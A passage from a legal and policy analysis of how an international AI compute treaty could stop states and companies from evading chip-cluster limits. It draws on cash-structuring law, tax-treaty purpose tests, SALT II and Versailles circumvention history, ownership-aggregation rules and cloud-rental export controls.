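Banks must also report suspicious transactions, and many became used to reporting customers whose deposits came close to $10,000. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, an amount near the threshold is not enough by itself to require a report. The transactions must total at least $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the rules. Banks that decide not to file a report need not record why. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, reports that a Treasury under secretary said spending time and money on reporting legitimate businesses for structuring was inefficient and unnecessary.

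Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an order requiring some businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN now encourages them to report customers who seem to be keeping transactions below $1,000.

Size would be even weaker evidence in a compute treaty, because H100s commonly come in servers of eight. Two servers make 16 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows without registration, so many lawful buyers would own exactly that number for ordinary reasons. If a country had 500 lawful two-server sites and ten that belonged to evaders, a presumption based on size alone would be wrong for about 98% of the sites. The presumption should require further evidence, such as a common owner combined with purchases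 made shortly after the treaty took effect. If the limit were lowered to 8 chips, lawful owners of a single server would be at the limit instead, and there would probably be more of them.

### One of the principal purposes

Under Article 7 of the OECD's multilateral tax convention, a country may refuse a treaty benefit, such as a lower tax rate on dividends, without proving what anyone privately thought. The test is whether it is "reasonable to conclude" from all the facts that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The taxpayer can still keep the benefit by showing that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty's rules.

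An arrangement with a sound business reason can fail this test if the tax saving was another main reason for it. This matters for AI chips because an evader can nearly always find some business reason for a second office. The last part of the test is also useful to drafters. The OECD's commentary on the same test in its model tax treaty gives the example of a company that owns 24% of another and buys more shares to reach 25%, the level at which a lower tax rate begins. The company plainly aimed to get the lower rate, but it keeps the benefit because it really does own the 25% that the treaty requires.

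One company with 17 H100s might sell one to avoid registration, while another might move its seventeenth chip to a different address and go on using all 17 together. The first company is now under the limit, but the second has kept the capacity that the limit was meant to restrict. A clause that requires proof only that a company wanted to be below the threshold treats the two alike.

This flexibility makes results hard to predict, since two tax authorities can reach different conclusions from the same facts. That is tolerable when the consequence is losing a tax benefit. For chips, the equivalent consequence would be that inspectors treat the divided sites as one cluster and the state has to register them.

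The table compares how certain a decision-maker must be in each of these settings. The last row comes from a dispute between states.

| Decision | What the evidence must show | Degree of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Seize structured money | A structuring violation | Probable cause |
| Keep it through civil forfeiture | Splitting, knowledge of the bank's duty and intent to evade it | More likely than not |
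| Convict someone of structuring | The same | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Refuse a tax treaty benefit | The benefit was one of the principal purposes | Reasonable to conclude |
| Hold Albania responsible for mines in its waters | Albania knew about them | No room for reasonable doubt |

### When the accused is a state

A purpose test is hard to apply to a government because the people involved in a decision may have different reasons for it. If a state-owned laboratory divides a cluster, the engineer may want more reliable power, the director may want fewer inspections, and the minister who signed the papers may not have thought about the division. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility make a state responsible for the acts of its officials and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. They do not specify whose reasons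 count as the state's, so a treaty with a purpose test would have to do so. A drafter could follow the tax convention and ask what purpose can reasonably be inferred from the arrangement itself.

The same articles contain no general requirement of fault, so whether a state must have intended or known something depends on the wording of the particular obligation. If a clause mentions neither intent nor knowledge, the usual starting point is a result test. A drafter who writes "to evade" requires proof of purpose instead.

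Evidence of purpose is also harder to get from a government than from a bank customer. The accused state controls the files and the witnesses and can keep both secret. A rival may have intercepted an incriminating message but be unwilling to reveal how. The International Court of Justice faced part of this problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory, and concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. But the court refused to presume knowledge from territorial control alone or to shift the burden of proof.

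That reasoning would work fairly well for a large registered facility under constant monitoring, where a government would almost certainly notice a hundred linked training runs, but badly for two offices with 16 chips each, which a government might well not know about.

A result test is easier to apply, although inspectors must still prove that the pieces belong to the same training run. It is arguably also fairer between states, because inspectors apply the same arithmetic to an ally and a rival, and a government can admit a violation without confessing to bad faith. For example, the IAEA could find that Iran should have reported its uranium import without deciding whether Iran had honestly misread its duties.

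The result test is unfair to a government that could not have known about a violation, for example because a foreign supplier gave one of its companies a false figure for a checkpoint's earlier training. The draft agreement is inconsistent here. Article V requires each state to "ensure" that all covered clusters are in declared facilities, which is a result test, but its next paragraph requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect new ones. A government that searched diligently but missed a hidden cluster would meet the second duty and fail the first. Article IV adds a duty based on knowledge, requiring a state to halt and report any oversized training run it discovers. The draft does not specify whether prompt reporting excuses the original failure, and this uncertainty gives governments a reason not to search thoroughly.

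It is better to make what must be proved depend on the consequence. An excessive total should be enough to stop a run, or to make a state register the hardware, whatever anyone intended. Sanctions should require knowledge or purpose. The American experience with split cash deposits supports this division only up to a point, because splitting a deposit of lawfully earned money does little harm beyond the missing report. The treaty exists to prevent models from being trained above the ceiling, and such a model is just as dangerous if its developer exceeded the ceiling by mistake. The duty to register chips is closer to the duty to report cash, so purpose matters more there.

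### "To evade" or "to cause"

Article V of the draft forbids states from disaggregating, concealing or reassigning chips "to evade" the duty to consolidate them, "or to cause" a covered cluster to lose that status. The first phrase is a purpose test. The second may cover only splits meant to end a cluster's coverage, or any split that has this effect. An accused government would argue for the narrower reading and its accusers for the broader one. Section 5324 avoids this ambiguity by putting the words about purpose first.

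The following cases show how much depends on what must be proved. Each starts with 24 H100s in one building, enough to require a declared facility, and ends with 12 at each of two sites that do no work together. All the cases assume that the clause has been amended to cover companies as well.

| What happened | Result | Knowledge that coverage would end | Purpose of evading | Rebuttable presumption |
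|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company splits the chips after an internal memo complains about inspections | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| A company unaware of the limit moves half because the building lacks power | Violation | None | None | None, if it shows the power problem |
| A company short of money sells half to a university, knowing that neither half will need registration | Violation | Violation | None | None, if it shows that the sale was genuine |
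| A government laboratory moves half and refuses to explain | Violation | Violation, if it knew the limit | Not proved | Violation |

The purpose test fails in the last case, the one that would worry other governments most. The result test treats splits caused by a power shortage or a genuine sale as violations, which would be harsh if sanctions followed automatically. The presumption gives the most sensible answers, but it works mainly against parties that offer no explanation. A government that planned ahead could prepare a false engineering report and claim to have the same power problem as the company.

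Anyone subject to a presumption also needs a real opportunity to rebut it before any penalty, which the owners in TIGTA's sample mostly lacked. The draft presumes that unauthorised development aims at superintelligence, and nothing in its wording lets a state prove otherwise.

Much of the ban on disaggregation could work without any inquiry into purpose. Article V already requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the Technical Body must approve the transfer before it goes ahead. The definition of "transfer" should include moving chips between two buildings with the same owner. A state that lets a company split a cluster without approval would then break the treaty, whatever the company's reasons. This would be a light burden on a company that sells chips to a university, because Article VI presumes approval for sales within and between member states.

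Neither provision helps if owners divide their clusters before the agreement takes effect. A reference date would solve this problem. The main rule could then be a result test: "Chips that formed part of a covered chip cluster on [date] remain subject to monitoring until the Technical Body approves their release." Under a second sentence, an owner who divides a cluster after that date without approval could be presumed to intend evasion, and the owner and the state could rebut that presumption before the Executive Council considers sanctions. The treaty would then need the words "to evade" only for attempts and for people who help others to split.

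## Forbidding states to evade through other states or by relabelling

A reference date can keep divided clusters under monitoring at home, but it does not bind a government that has the training done in another country. Treaties often address this with a non-circumvention clause, a promise not to defeat the treaty's limits by indirect means. Governments have disagreed about how much this promise adds, because states must already carry out every treaty in good faith.

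### What good faith already requires

Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires states to perform every treaty in force "in good faith". Article 31 requires them to interpret treaties in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning and in light of their object and purpose. But in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the International Court of Justice held that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist.

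The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids states to conduct oversized training runs or to permit them within their jurisdiction, which leaves a gap. A government that pays a laboratory in a non-member state to carry out such a run can argue that it has done neither, and its accusers would have to persuade a judge that paying for a run counts as conducting it.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty before it enters into force, until the state makes clear that it will not join. Buying more chips in that period probably would not breach this duty, since inspectors could monitor them later. Training a very large model might, because the model would still be usable once the treaty applied. At the draft agreement's assumed chip speed, 100,000 H100s would pass the agreement's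 ceiling in under three hours and could perform 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in six months. Using Article 25 is safer than arguing about the treaty's purpose. It allows part of a treaty to apply provisionally before the whole enters into force, so the ceiling could apply from the day of signature.

Two other articles limit the reach of good faith. Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally cover acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party unless that state consents.

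An express clause can forbid a route that the other articles leave open and make it easier for other states to respond to a violation. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach to include violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty" (as reprinted by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states). Such a breach can entitle the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. A drafter can remove some doubt by stating that the non-circumvention clause is essential in this sense.

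### The wording of SALT II

In SALT II (1979), the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. In Article XII, each side promised "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", whether "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *SALT II Text*).

Because the promise is not to circumvent the treaty's "provisions", an accuser has to point to a particular limit that the other side is getting around, and cannot rely on the treaty's general aim. "Through" clearly covers a state that uses another as its instrument, but may not cover selling a missile to an ally that wants it for its own defence. "In any other manner" covers every other route but provides no test for recognising one. The article also does not specify whether a state must intend to evade a limit, or whether it is enough that its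 actions have that effect.

Many articles of SALT II come with "agreed statements" and "common understandings" that settle what their terms mean. Article XII has none.

The treaty deals with relabelling in much more detail elsewhere:

- Missiles and bombers count toward the limits even if they are in storage, in reserve or under repair. They stop counting only when their owner destroys them or follows an agreed procedure for removing them.
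- Launchers used only for testing or training are exempt from the main limit, but neither side may increase their number by 15% or more, or convert them into ordinary launchers.
- A bomber can leave the count after conversion only if it has "functionally related observable differences" that indicate whether it can still do a bomber's job.
- Neither side may convert unarmed pilotless aircraft into long-range cruise missiles.

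The test for bombers would be strict if a treaty applied it to AI chips, because a cluster that answers users' queries usually has the same kinds of chips as one that trains models. There would seldom be a visible difference to justify an exemption. The draft agreement avoids the problem by requiring monitoring of every covered cluster, whatever its use. A negotiator who wanted to exempt commercial services or military computing would have to find a physical difference that inspectors could check.

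### What Moscow wanted and what Washington told NATO

The Soviet Union had asked for much stronger wording. A joint draft of November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, includes two Soviet articles. One would have banned actions that could lead to the agreement being weakened or circumvented, through third states or otherwise, and the other would have banned giving strategic arms to other states or helping to develop them, in particular by handing over components, technical descriptions or blueprints. The Soviet Union also wanted an assurance that the United States would reduce the nuclear systems it had stationed within reach of Soviet territory. American officials planned to delete both articles and postpone the issue.

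The dispute came to centre on the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead and flies too low for most radar to detect. The United States was developing long-range versions, and its European allies wanted access to them. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) reports that in September 1977 Soviet negotiators insisted on precise language against passing strategic weapons technology to third parties, a demand clearly aimed at NATO's European members.

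The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* recounts that European worries about this became public in December 1977. That month the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told NATO ministers that nothing in the proposed treaty would prevent the eventual deployment of long-range cruise missiles in Europe, and that the United States had not committed to withholding the technology. In April 1978 the Soviet side tentatively offered to drop the specific ban in exchange for a general non-circumvention clause. Huisken thinks American flexibility over nuclear-armed cruise missiles in Europe may have helped prompt the offer.

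But the allies had a more immediate concern, the State Department's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (1979), which barred both sides from deploying land-based or sea-based cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres until the end of 1981. Papers Past's *Some misgivings in Europe*, a press report from May 1979, explains that missiles within this limit could not reach Soviet territory from Western Europe. American officials replied that the longer-range missiles would not be ready by then anyway.

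Shortly after the signing in June 1979, the United States gave NATO its interpretation of Article XII. It said the article only made explicit a duty that every party to a treaty already has, and that it would continue to decide allies' requests for weapons and technology case by case. Under Article 31 of the United Nations convention, a statement like this forms part of a treaty's context only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. The Soviet Union had good reason not to accept it, since the American reading gave the Soviets nothing in return for the ban they had dropped.

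Article XII's vague wording let the negotiators avoid settling an argument that had been open since at least 1975, but it caused problems later. In December 1979, NATO decided to station 464 American ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, and the first arrived in 1983. In January 1984, the Soviet government accused the United States of circumventing SALT II by deploying them. The United States could answer that no provision limited the missiles' range by then, because the protocol's limit was due to expire two years before they arrived. Even if both sides had ratified the treaty, a longer-lasting range limit would have protected the Soviet Union better than Article XII.

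Article XII never had a full legal test because SALT II did not enter into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each side was bound only to avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, until it made clear that it would not join. The history therefore shows how governments argue about a catch-all clause, but not how a court would apply one.

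### Submarines designed in The Hague and pilots trained at Lipetsk

Germany relied on other countries from the start to evade the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. The treaty, in force from January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade it an air force, tanks and poison gas. Article 191 banned building or acquiring submarines, even commercial ones, "in Germany".

Those two words left room for work abroad. In July 1922, German shipbuilders set up an engineering office in The Hague, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, which the German navy secretly supported. It designed submarines that foreign yards built for foreign customers. Two were launched in Rotterdam in 1927 and went to Turkey, five went to Finland, and a Spanish yard built another that Turkey later bought. One of the Finnish boats, launched in 1933, was the prototype for Germany's Type II submarine.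 Hitler renounced the treaty's military limits in March 1935, and a yard in Kiel launched the first new German submarine three months later.

The German army trained and tested weapons at sites in the Soviet Union under secret agreements that followed the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922. Its flying school at Lipetsk trained about 120 fighter pilots between 1925 and 1933, using some 50 Dutch-built Fokker aircraft. A tank school near Kazan trained a few dozen officers, and a third site tested poison gas. These numbers are small compared with a modern air force or army, but they gave Germany a continuing supply of experienced people who could train others.

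A non-circumvention clause might have made the office in The Hague illegal even though nobody was building submarines in Germany. It would have added much less at Lipetsk, because the treaty already forbade Germany to have military pilots anywhere. That ban was hard to enforce there. Allied inspectors could work only in Germany, and neither the Netherlands nor the Soviet Union had joined the treaty. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the cooperation with the Soviet Union in December 1926, but the Allies still withdrew their inspectors from Germany the next month.

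### Tanks east of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed on 19 November 1990, let NATO and the Warsaw Pact each keep a total of 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. During the talks, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 pieces of such equipment east of the Urals, including some 16,000 tanks. This broke no rule, because the treaty did not yet exist and its limits would never apply there, but it let the Soviet Union keep a great deal of equipment that it would otherwise have had to destroy.

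The Soviet Union also transferred three army divisions to its coastal defence forces. It then claimed that neither their equipment nor that of its naval infantry counted, because the negotiators had agreed to leave naval forces out of the talks. The other signatories answered that the treaty covered every tank in the area, whichever service operated it. The dispute concerned 1,725 armoured vehicles, 1,080 artillery pieces and 933 tanks, about 7% of the 13,150 tanks that the Soviet Union could keep in the area.

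Western governments delayed ratification until the Soviet Union gave way, and the two sides reached an agreement on 14 June 1991. In a legally binding statement, the Soviet government committed to offset the naval and coastal equipment with equal cuts in its other forces. It also made a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. Russia inherited this pledge but did not meet the deadline.

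The settlement replaced a dispute about principle with figures that each side could check. It also depended on the other signatories discovering the transfers while they could still refuse to bring the treaty into force. They would have had much less leverage two years later.

Moving chips is also more dangerous than moving tanks, because chips work equally well in another country, while a tank east of the Urals is further from a possible front. If a state moved 30,000 H100s to a non-member before signing, the chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours.

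### Naming the routes

A treaty can forbid each of these manoeuvres in specific terms.

| Route | How states used it | Rule for a compute treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Having the work done abroad | German submarine design in The Hague | The ceiling covers training that a state conducts, funds, directs or staffs anywhere |
| Supplying a non-member | The transfers to NATO allies that Moscow feared | No AI chips, checkpoints or training software for a non-member that has not accepted monitoring |
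| Moving stock before signature | Soviet equipment sent east of the Urals | Each state accounts for all the AI chips it had on a date before the talks began |
| Changing the label | Army divisions transferred to coastal defence | Chips count whoever operates them and whatever their stated use, including chips in storage |

The draft agreement already forbids states to assist prohibited research, and the first rule extends this ban to training. That rule applies to governments, so private companies that own subsidiaries or rent cloud computing abroad need separate rules.

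The baseline date should come before the talks open, and preferably before governments announce them. Several limits in SALT II refer to missiles flight-tested by 1 May 1979, 48 days before the signing and eight days before the American secretary of state announced that the negotiations were complete. That was early enough for new types of missile, which take years to develop and need test flights that the other side can observe. The same margin would have covered only a small part of the Soviet transfers, which took place over many months of negotiation, and chips are easier to move than tanks.

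An early baseline date has drawbacks, because older records are worse and some owners will have sold their chips lawfully. States should therefore have to account for chips but not recover them. If a state had 100,000 H100-equivalents on the baseline date and declares 70,000 at signature, it would have to show what happened to the other 30,000. The clause should state the date expressly because, under the Vienna Convention, treaties are presumed not to apply retroactively.

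The rule on supplying non-members will probably be the hardest to negotiate. A treaty cannot bind a state that stays outside it, but it can restrict what members send to that state. Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets an outside state accept an obligation in writing without joining the treaty, so a member could sell chips to a non-member that agreed to have them registered and inspected. Similarly, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards.

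The Soviet proposal of 1975 is a useful model for the list of banned transfers because it covered technical knowledge as well as weapons. A member that sent a partly trained model to a non-member would give away most of the computing that went into it without exporting any chips. NATO's objection would return if a member's close allies stayed outside the agreement and wanted to keep cooperating. The two superpowers accepted a ban on transfers in their 1972 treaty on missile defences, where they also promised not to deploy the systems abroad, but that was easier because neither had much interest in sharing them.

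### The case against a catch-all

Any list of forbidden ways to evade a treaty will miss some, and a clause like Article XII is meant to cover the rest. The objection is that such a clause lets governments accuse each other of violations that inspectors have no way to check. Inspectors can count chips or calculate the compute in a training run, but they cannot measure whether a state has circumvented a treaty "in any other manner". A rival could use those words to challenge a research laboratory abroad, chip sales to an ally or even an improvement in training software.

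Specific rules do not prevent accusations either. The Los Angeles Times' *Treaties* reports that in 1985 President Reagan accused Moscow of violating SALT II, partly by testing a second new type of missile when the treaty allowed only one. The Soviet Union replied that the missile was an updated version of an old one. Because the treaty defined a new type partly by a difference of more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight a missile can carry to its target), the two governments could at least argue about a measurement. Moscow's complaint about cruise missiles in Europe, by contrast, depended on what "circumvent" meant.

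A catch-all clause also does not help detect evasion. Even with a general promise in the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies would have had no inspectors at Lipetsk. The clause becomes useful after someone uncovers an arrangement that the drafters did not foresee. Without it, the accused government would reply that nothing in the text forbids the arrangement.

That use justifies including a catch-all, provided that an accusation under it leads first to an explanation rather than a penalty. One possible wording is: "No Party shall defeat the limits of this Agreement by any other indirect means. A Party suspected of doing so shall explain the activity within 30 days." If the explanation did not resolve the dispute, it could go to a commission. States could not impose sanctions until the commission had identified the limit that the activity defeated. The parties should also attach a short agreed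 list of prohibited and permitted acts, such as paying for a prohibited run abroad (prohibited) and selling monitored chips to an ally (permitted). If the two governments had attached such a list to Article XII, they would have had to settle the question of cruise missiles before signing, or admit that they could not.

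## Reaching through shell companies and rented foreign computing

A clause that bars governments from funding or staffing foreign training runs does not cover a private company that buys chips through subsidiaries or rents them abroad. A company that wanted 320 H100s without registering any could buy them through twenty small companies, each taking 16, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves unregistered. Each small company would spend about $500,000 at 2025 prices. If the links between sites did not slow the work, the chips would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks.

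If inspectors can prove that the twenty sites are training one model, the draft already counts them as one cluster, whoever owns them. Share registers, loan agreements and rental contracts are easier to obtain than that proof. A clause can use these records to decide which buyers to treat as one when registering hardware and adding up each customer's computing use.

### Adding up owners

The US Treasury freezes the property of people and companies on its sanctions lists. Under its 50% rule, it also freezes the property of any company in which listed owners hold half or more, even if that company is not listed itself. Since 2014 the Treasury has added together the shares of different listed owners, so the rule now covers a company in which two of them hold 40% each, which it previously did not.

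The rule also applies through layers of companies. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers B, although the person's economic share in B is only a quarter. If the person instead owns a quarter of each of two companies, and each of those owns half of company C, the person's economic share in C is also a quarter, but the rule does not cover C. An owner who knows the rule can therefore choose an ownership structure that avoids it.

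The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), adopted a similar test in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. According to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025), the restrictions had previously applied only to the listed company and branches that were not legally distinct from it, so a separate subsidiary could keep buying. The new rule extended them to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30% and 20% together meet the test. A seller who is unsure who owns a buyer must find out or apply for a licence.

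The rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its limits on rare earth exports (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). A treaty should contain its own ownership test, because a government can trade away a test that exists only in its national regulations.

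The Affiliates Rule also leaves out American companies, even those a listed party owns outright. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes a bill that would require BIS to review whether such companies can obtain products their foreign parents cannot. A similar exemption in a treaty would be unjustified, since a domestic subsidiary can train a model as well as a foreign one.

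### Control, money and the finished model

Ownership is easy to check, but a company can direct another without owning half of it. It may appoint most of the directors, or have a contract that lets it decide what the chips do. The Affiliates Rule does not automatically cover companies controlled in these ways. A compute treaty could add a test of actual control, based on who can start and stop work on the chips.

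Funding can also link sites, since one company could pay for the chips at ten of them without owning shares in any. A test of common benefit is based on who will receive the trained model. It helps against partners with no financial ties, because an evader gains little from a split run unless somebody hands over the parameters at the end.

The following example applies all of these tests to a company called Delta, which has arranged for five other companies to hold 16 H100s each.

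| Buyer | Connection to Delta | Test that links it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delta owns 60% | Ownership |
| B | Delta owns 30% and A owns 20% | Ownership, with shares added together |
| C | Delta owns 40% and appoints most of the directors | Control in fact |
| D | Delta owns nothing but paid for the chips | Common funding |
| E | Delta owns and pays for nothing but will receive the model | Common benefit |

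The ownership test finds 32 chips, which would take a year to perform 10^24 FLOP. All the tests together find 80, which would take less than five months.

The wider tests also link unrelated companies. A bank may lend to fifty start-ups that train separate models, and anyone who downloads an open model benefits from it. Funding should therefore count only if the funder also has a say in how the chips are used or a claim on the model. Benefit should count only if someone has a right to the parameters before publication or a right to exclude others from them. Even then, such a link should lead to registration and questions, not to a finding that anyone has broken the treaty, because Delta might have five partners with five separate projects.

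California's vetoed SB 1047 would have told courts to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies and make them jointly liable. This applied only if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and the structure frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages. The provision determined who would pay after a violation, but not whose computing counted towards the threshold. It also required proof of purpose, so it would be a poor way to decide which chips to register. It belongs in the national laws that carry out a treaty, where it would stop a rich parent company from leaving a subsidiary with no assets to pay the fine.

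### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

When a company rents chips, its cloud provider's billing records show how much computing it bought. But unless the provider asks, it usually does not know who owns the customer, whether the customer rents the chips to someone else, or who will get the trained model.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer by name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses. They would also have had to identify each customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%. Another provision would have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement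 in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

The proposal would have helped with shell companies that one person secretly owns. It would have helped less with a subsidiary of a large listed company, which may have no individual owner with 25%. The provider would then learn the names of some managers, but a treaty inspector needs the name of the parent company. Five partners with 20% each would also fall below the 25% threshold, although a provider might still identify the one in charge.

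Even if each provider identifies its customers, it cannot see how much a customer rents from all providers combined. The providers would have to send their rental figures to one body, such as the draft agreement's Coalition Technical Body, which could add them up without disclosing one provider's business to another.

### An American rule for rented chips

For years, American export law treated renting out a chip differently from shipping it. BIS had advised that computing services were not exports, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. On the usual reading, a Chinese company that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

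The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote use of controlled chips and penalise violations. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

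*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has been in effect since 19 November and applies to data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that BIS adds up over all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 H100s.

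Several parts of the rule would be useful in a treaty:

- It counts capacity across "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads, including those with only a digital link.
- It covers access through intermediaries. As Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, this includes customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, which is a form of the common benefit test.
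- It applies again when the use changes. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts providing computing above the threshold to a restricted company.
- Suppliers have to obtain the results of a data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

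The presumption about silence works particularly well against shell companies because it gives the customer a reason to disclose its owners. But the information still has to pass along a chain of contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. A treaty could require every reseller to pass on the final user's identity and the amount of computing sold.

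The threshold is far too high for a treaty like the draft. It is 47 times the draft's registration limit, and 757 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A customer could also stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of two operators whose data centres are not linked. Law firms also describe the counting differently. Katten refers to the computing that a data centre provides to "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that "companies" receive. If ten unrelated Chinese customers rent 100 H100s each, the data centre exceeds the threshold only if the rule adds their rentals together. A treaty should specify whether to combine unrelated customers.

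BIS says that a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a restricted company would be its main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing. NVIDIA reportedly refuses to sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A percentage is a bad measure for a treaty because it allows a customer more computing in a larger data centre. A customer could rent 4,900 chips in a 10,000-chip data centre and stay under a 50% limit, but would exceed it by renting all the chips in a 20-chip office.

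WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, given the agency's earlier advice and its support for the bill in Congress. A treaty can avoid that argument by stating that anyone who directs a training run counts as conducting it, whether they own the chips, rent them or use them through someone else.

### Chips in Indonesia, Malaysia and Shanghai

Companies have already trained on chips in third countries on a large scale, and mostly openly. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Later reports said that ByteDance trained its Doubao models,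 and Alibaba its Qwen models, on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. Such renting was lawful on the usual reading of the rules. A customer that used less than half of a data centre would have complied even under the reading that BIS now gives its 2023 rule, as long as the chips were not bought on its behalf.

According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish report relaying the Wall Street Journal's findings from autumn 2025, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 banned NVIDIA chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal covered 32 racks and was worth up to $100 million. By the BIS measure, these racks equal about 5,200 H100s, nearly seven times the new threshold, and could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. The Indonesian operator bought the hardware only after finding its Chinese customer. The arrangement was lawful if renting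 was not an export, but under BIS's present interpretation it could be a violation if INF Tech was the main user.

The largest known case, which is still under investigation, involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. Megaspeed became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia and provided computing to Chinese companies. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which cover $13.3 billion of NVIDIA hardware. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* lists two large entries for Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

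Both entries come to about $3.5 million per system, close to the price of the racks in the INF Tech deal, so the systems were probably racks of 72 chips. If so, the 440 systems would equal roughly 70,000 H100s and could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four hours. But the records are contract approvals, which do not prove that anyone delivered the machines. They also do not identify the final users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely or whether any hardware went to China. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

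An ownership test connects Apex to Alibaba, but it would connect Megaspeed to Alibaba only if Alibaba held enough of Megaspeed's shares. Apex reportedly made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies, and a test of common funding would detect payments of that size.

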